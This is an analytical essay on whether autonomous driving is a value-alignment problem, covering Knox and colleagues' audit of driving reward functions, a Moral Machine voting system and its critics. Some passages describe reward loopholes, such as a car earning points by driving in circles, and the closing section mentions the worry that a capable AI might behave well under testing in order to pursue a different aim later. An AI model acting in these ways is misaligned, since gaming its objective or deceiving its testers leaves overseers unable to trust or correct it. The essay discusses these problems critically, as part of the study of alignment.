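Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that weighting by searching for a reward function under which the recorded driving scores better than the alternatives. If drivers regularly wait three seconds to give a cyclist an extra half-metre, the software raises the weight on clearance until waiting scores higher than squeezing past. Other methods learn from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that these techniques traditionally learn only the weights, so a designer still has to list which factors should matter.

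The last route is a vote, in which software predicts what the public would choose in a dilemma and the car follows the result.

### Rewards that favour a crash over staying parked

The best evidence that objectives matter comes from hand-written reward functions. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and devised eight checks for a bad reward function. Two of the checks compare the same three drives: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking space.

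Almost anybody would put the crash last. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine scored the crash above staying parked. These are the scores for one that failed and the two that passed:

| Reward function | Finish | Stay parked | Crash halfway | Driving beats parking if crashes are rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | No limit |
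| LeTS-Drive, for driving through crowds | −31 | −120 | −2,342 | One per 1.02 km |
| Crossing junctions with a blocked view | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | One per 0.11 km |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the paper prints −515.71. Its own formula gives −2,342, which is also the value its final answer requires.)

As Knox and colleagues describe the CARLA reward, the car earned one point per metre and lost 0.00002 points for wrecking itself completely. The penalty for a total wreck was therefore equal to the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A crash also ended the trip, so the car could earn no more points, and in that way the reward did favour finishing. But it did not favour staying parked when a crash was certain.

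The last column comes from a check on how much risk a reward function accepts. A simple example shows how it works. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash. On a trip of L kilometres, finishing scores L, crashing halfway scores L/2 − 100, and staying parked scores 0. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when:

pL + (1 − p)(L/2 − 100) = 0

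p / (1 − p) = 100/L − 1/2

The left side of the second line is the number of successful trips per crash. Adding the half-trip that ends in the crash and multiplying by L gives the distance driven per crash:

(100/L − 1/2 + 1/2) × L = 100 km

With 10-km trips, for example, the car completes 9.5 trips per crash on average. It earns 95 points for those trips and 5 for the half-trip before the crash, then loses 100 for the crash. A crash therefore cancels the points from 100 km of driving, whatever the length of the trip, so this reward function gives a higher score to a car that crashes every 101 km than to one that stays parked.

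None of the nine published functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Under the most cautious one, LeTS-Drive's, a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such a teenager does and still be rated acceptable. Their estimate for the teenager is equivalent to about one crash every 2,000 km, so the penalty in the example would have to rise from 100 to 2,000 to set even that standard. Knox and colleagues assume that drinking multiplies the crash risk by 37, so matching a sober driver of the same age would require a penalty of about 75,000.

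This check tests only whether a car should drive at all. A car trained with the 100-point penalty would still score higher by crashing less. But it would also accept an extra 1% chance of a crash, which lowers its expected score by about one point, whenever doing so gained it more than a kilometre of progress.

Researchers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. If it is too high at the start of training, a network that can't yet drive may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The reward functions also came from research projects, one of them built on a racing game, so we can't infer from them what penalties robotaxi companies use.

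Another common fault is rewarding a style of driving instead of its results. Knox and colleagues found this in 13 of the 19 publications. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. A reward for progress can also have a loophole that lets the car collect points by driving in circles.

All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This can hide a bad objective, because a reward that produces decent driving in one simulated town may not do so in another town or after longer training.

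### A vote among models of 1.3 million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built the best-known voting system. They used 18.3 million choices that 1.3 million people had made in the Moral Machine game. The system works in four steps:

1. It describes each outcome as a list of numbers, such as how many men, women, children and dogs die, and whether they were crossing legally.
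2. It gives each voter a set of weights, β, that best explains that person's choices.
3. It averages everybody's weights into a single set.
4. In an emergency, it scores each available outcome with the average weights, and the car takes the one with the highest score.

In the second step, the probability that a voter prefers outcome X to outcome Z is:

P(X over Z) = Φ(β · (X − Z))

The expression in brackets is the weighted difference between the outcomes, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns it into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under this model, many common voting rules would allow the outcome with the highest average score to win, so the car can choose that outcome without computing a vote in the last second before a crash.

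Averaging voters' preferences can overrule a majority if the minority's preferences are strong enough. Suppose one voter prefers X with a weighted difference of 3, and two voters prefer Z with a difference of 1 each. The average is (3 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33 in favour of X. But the three voters' probabilities of choosing X are 99.9%, 15.9% and 15.9%, which average 44%, so Z would win a full vote.

Such cases were rare in tests. The shortcut agreed with a full vote among the modelled voters 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. These figures measure how well the average represents the models, not whether the models represent the people or whether the choices are ethical. Each person had made only about 14 choices, and in a separate test on invented voters, even 30 choices per voter identified the right winner only 84% of the time.

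Noothigattu and colleagues meant the vote to be a last resort, for cases where the car can't avoid a collision and the law doesn't settle what to do. They also acknowledge that their data leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, which a planner needs to weigh almost any real choice.

### Whose preference, and in what units?

Treating driving as value alignment assumes that people share a preference somebody can write down, that surveys or driving records reveal it, and that the car has enough information to apply it. It also assumes that cars fail mainly because they have the wrong values.

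People do agree on a good deal. Knox and colleagues could use the parked car as a test only because hardly anyone would prefer a certain crash to staying parked. But even an agreed goal can be hard to put into a formula. Knox and colleagues tried scoring a car by the share of its route that it completes. One taxi service might always drop its passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but the researchers would much rather use the service that cancels.

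They also suggest converting every outcome into money, so that a designer can add up time, fuel and injuries. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to the passengers, and the formula counts only travel and deaths. Driving then scores higher than parking as long as the fleet kills fewer than one person per 11.6 million km. American roads had about one death per 148 million km in 2013, so driving would still score higher with a fleet almost 13 times as deadly.

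A planner that adds up benefits and risks in dollars would choose the safer of two equally quick trajectories. But in that sum, a dollar gained by a passenger cancels a dollar's worth of risk to a pedestrian, who gets nothing from the trip. Designers can give the pedestrian's risk more weight, though the prices alone don't determine how much more.

Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and local residents among the stakeholders, and expect the right balance between their interests to vary by region. One person can also hold conflicting preferences. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but were reluctant to buy one. People therefore agree on only part of what a car should aim for, mostly what it should avoid. Someone with the authority to decide has to settle the rest, where interests compete.

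### What votes and driving records reveal

The philosopher Hubert Etienne objects to reaching that settlement by vote. In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the abstract of a talk, he calls the thinking behind the Moral Machine incompatible with moral investigation. He also describes computational social choice, the theory behind systems like the one Noothigattu and colleagues built, as a great danger to democracies.

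Rigley (2022) summarises Etienne's reasons in a piece that shares the title of Etienne's paper, *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*. Etienne objects that the Moral Machine's users were unrepresentative, that a popular choice isn't necessarily right, and that users gave quick reactions without having to justify them. In his words, "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge".

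Edmond Awad, who helped to run the Moral Machine experiment, has said that its purpose was only to describe people's preferences, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). But he was also one of the researchers who then used its data to automate decisions. *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* calls the experiment essentially a market survey on whether the public will accept a dangerous technology.

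Noothigattu and colleagues reply that averaging cancels out much of the noise from careless answers. That works for random mistakes but not for a prejudice that many voters share. They also cite a later project in which a few dozen people involved in a Pittsburgh food charity voted on where donations should go. Many of them answered up to 100 questions, and models of their preferences predicted their choices about 90% of the time. This is a good answer to the complaint that voters are uninformed, but it doesn't show that a popular decision is the right one. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that Noothigattu and colleagues call their system's decisions "credible" without directly claiming that they are ethical.

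The same paper argues that leaving race and ethnicity out of such a system is itself an ethical choice, so designers need some standard besides public preference.

Etienne also fears that automated moral decisions break the chain of responsibility, because a car isn't a moral agent. A vote could make this worse, since a company might blame the voters for a death that none of them had considered. The company should remain responsible for any formula it installs, including one derived from a survey. Etienne's broader case against self-driving cars is weaker, as Rigley says. He argues, for example, that the cars would kill different people from those who die now, and so would save different people rather than more people. The same could be said against seat belts, which occasionally kill somebody who would have survived without one.

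Driving records are useful because they show what people do when driving safely takes longer, but people often don't act as they should. Suppose a driver passes a 400-metre row of parked cars at 25 mph instead of 15, which saves 24 seconds but adds a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring a child. If the software assumes that the driver knew the risk, it infers that the driver would not give up 24 million seconds, or about nine months, of travel time to prevent the injury. More probably, the driver never thought about the risk. The recording is identical in both cases, so the software can't distinguish indifference to children from a mistaken belief about the danger.

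A network trained by imitation can copy drivers' choices without being given the reasons for them, but it will also learn to pass parked cars at 25 mph if those drivers do. Training it only on careful drivers helps, but developers need a standard from outside the data, such as traffic law or injury statistics, to decide who counts as careful.

The records also come mainly from drivers. A driver who forces a pedestrian to jump back supplies the demonstration, with no input from the pedestrian. Passenger ratings also leave out people outside the car, as does Knox and colleagues' suggestion of checking whether passengers use the service again.

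Knox and colleagues see no way to verify a learned reward function without already knowing the right one. Their checks can still catch gross errors, such as a function that gives a crash a higher score than staying parked, without anyone having to know exactly what its weights should be.

### Good values and a wrong picture of the road

Even a perfect objective is useful only if the car can determine which action would achieve it. This is hard because, as Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* stresses, the car has to make a sequence of decisions in a changing and uncertain environment.

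In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, describes a crash from June 2022. A Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across traffic, then braked to a stop in the middle of the junction. It had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, but that car was going too fast to do so. The car continued straight and hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both vehicles.

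In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car's software had estimated the position of the bus's rear end from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the bus correctly. Raising the penalty for hitting a bus from 100 to a million would probably not have prevented the crash, because the software was wrong about where the back of the bus was.

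Cummings argues that human error has moved from driving to coding, and she blames faulty software for crashes at several companies. The Tempe crash and the Cruise dragging also involved serious errors in tracking or locating a person. These cases are strong evidence that wrong values are not the main cause of every failure, and perhaps not of most. But they don't show how common such failures are, because Cummings chose crashes that illustrate her point. She also writes in her 2023 article that neural networks struggle with basic operations in unfamiliar settings, a claim that is hard to apply without qualification to a fleet that now has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

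Mistaken priorities also occur. In its freeway recall, Waymo listed wrong prioritising as a possible cause, and its cars passed stopped school buses partly because of a rule about clearing the way. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking in Tempe was a deliberate compromise between avoiding false alarms and responding to real emergencies. In each case, the priority contributed to the harm together with a wrong or uncertain description of the scene, so correcting either might have prevented it.

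Some of the relevant values are those of the companies developing the cars. Cummings expects companies to cut corners to reach the market unless regulators stop them, and a company can release its software too early even if the software's cost function is excellent.

### The choices that perfect perception leaves open

The case for treating driving as value alignment is strongest when the car makes no mistakes about the facts. Suppose a fleet passes a school a million times a year, and its estimates of risk are exactly right. Driving the 100 metres outside the gates at 15 mph instead of 20 adds 3.7 seconds to each trip, or about 1,000 hours a year. Suppose it also prevents one serious injury to a child each year.

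Better predictions can make the estimates of delay and injuries more accurate, but they can't determine how much delay is acceptable to prevent an injury. Most people would accept 1,000 hours of delay, spread over a million trips, to keep one child safe. Many would reject the same delay if the slower speed prevented only one injury every thousand years. Somebody has to set the speed for the cases in between.

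Assertiveness raises the same question. A car joining a busy road can wait for a gap that affects nobody, or take a smaller one and make the driver behind brake gently. Always waiting delays its passengers and the queue behind them, while always pushing in delays other people and adds a little to their risk. The Cruise car that stopped halfway through its turn had misread the other driver, but Cummings also calls the turn aggressive. How sure a car must be before it crosses in front of oncoming traffic depends partly on how much risk its designers are willing to impose on others.

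How to distribute risk is also a value choice. The fleet in the earlier example, which drove 10 cm closer to cyclists, would shift injuries onto them even if it measured every distance perfectly.

Perception and values aren't fully separate, because better sensing can reduce conflicts between values such as speed and safety. If a roadside camera shows that nobody is behind a parked van, the car can pass faster without endangering anyone. More braking grip or a wider road has a similar effect. A developer with a limited budget will often do more good by removing a conflict than by refining how the planning software weighs the values involved. But some conflicts will remain on any street that cars share with pedestrians, and the software will contain a trade-off between those values even if nobody chose it deliberately.

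Driving is therefore partly a value-alignment problem. Values matter most in routine decisions about speed, distance and caution, which the Moral Machine did not cover.

### Driving as a model for other AI

Several writers use cars to explain how to align AI in general. AIhub illustrates the problem with self-driving cars and hiring algorithms. Krzysztof Sołoducha, of the Military University of Technology in Poland, starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He uses the Moral Machine's results to propose a version that divides people into clusters, and suggests it as a model for how autonomous machines should make decisions.

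Clusters show disagreements that a single average would hide. But the game recorded quick answers to unfamiliar questions, which are poor evidence of what people would want after careful thought.

Even Etienne regards self-driving cars as an important case study for AI ethics, according to the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs' *Hubert Etienne Reviews Ethical Questions Relating to Autonomous Vehicles*. Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, draws five lessons from them for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker":

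- Human errors in coding replace human errors in operation.
- Failures can be surprising.
- Estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty.
- Maintaining a system matters as much as creating it.
- Designers have to consider its effects on the wider system around it.

Several problems in self-driving also arise in other AI systems, though none of them is about choosing the right values. A driving model that has learned what buses look like in one city can fail when the fleet moves to another, and a language model can likewise be out of date. Knox and colleagues suspect that the reward faults they found are common in other tasks. Any system that learns from human behaviour can also wrongly treat actions based on mistaken beliefs as evidence of what people want.

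Other features of driving make it an unusually easy case. A car has a bounded task, which is to reach a destination by steering, accelerating and braking. A general-purpose assistant may be asked for medical advice, computer code and a wedding speech within an hour, and no short list of outcomes covers all its tasks. Driving also has a detailed body of law that settles many conflicts before a designer has to, and courts can examine the cases it leaves open. Most of what people ask an assistant to do is not covered by such specific rules.

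Injuries on the road are visible, and researchers can compare them per mile with those caused by human drivers. If an assistant gives slightly bad advice to millions of people, there may be no equivalent of a crash report and no agreed rate of bad human advice for comparison. A car can also usually stop when its software can't interpret a situation, although stopping is an imperfect fallback. An AI system that manages a power grid may have no fallback as simple.

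Alignment researchers also worry that a capable system might behave well during tests so that it can pursue a different aim later. A planner that scores the next few seconds of driving has little scope to do this, so a good safety record on the road is weak evidence that the same methods would work for a system that could. The difficulties of specifying what a car should do are more informative. If people with traffic law, crash statistics and a narrow task still can't agree on how to weigh a delay against a risk to a pedestrian, designers of more general systems should not expect to get their objective from a survey.
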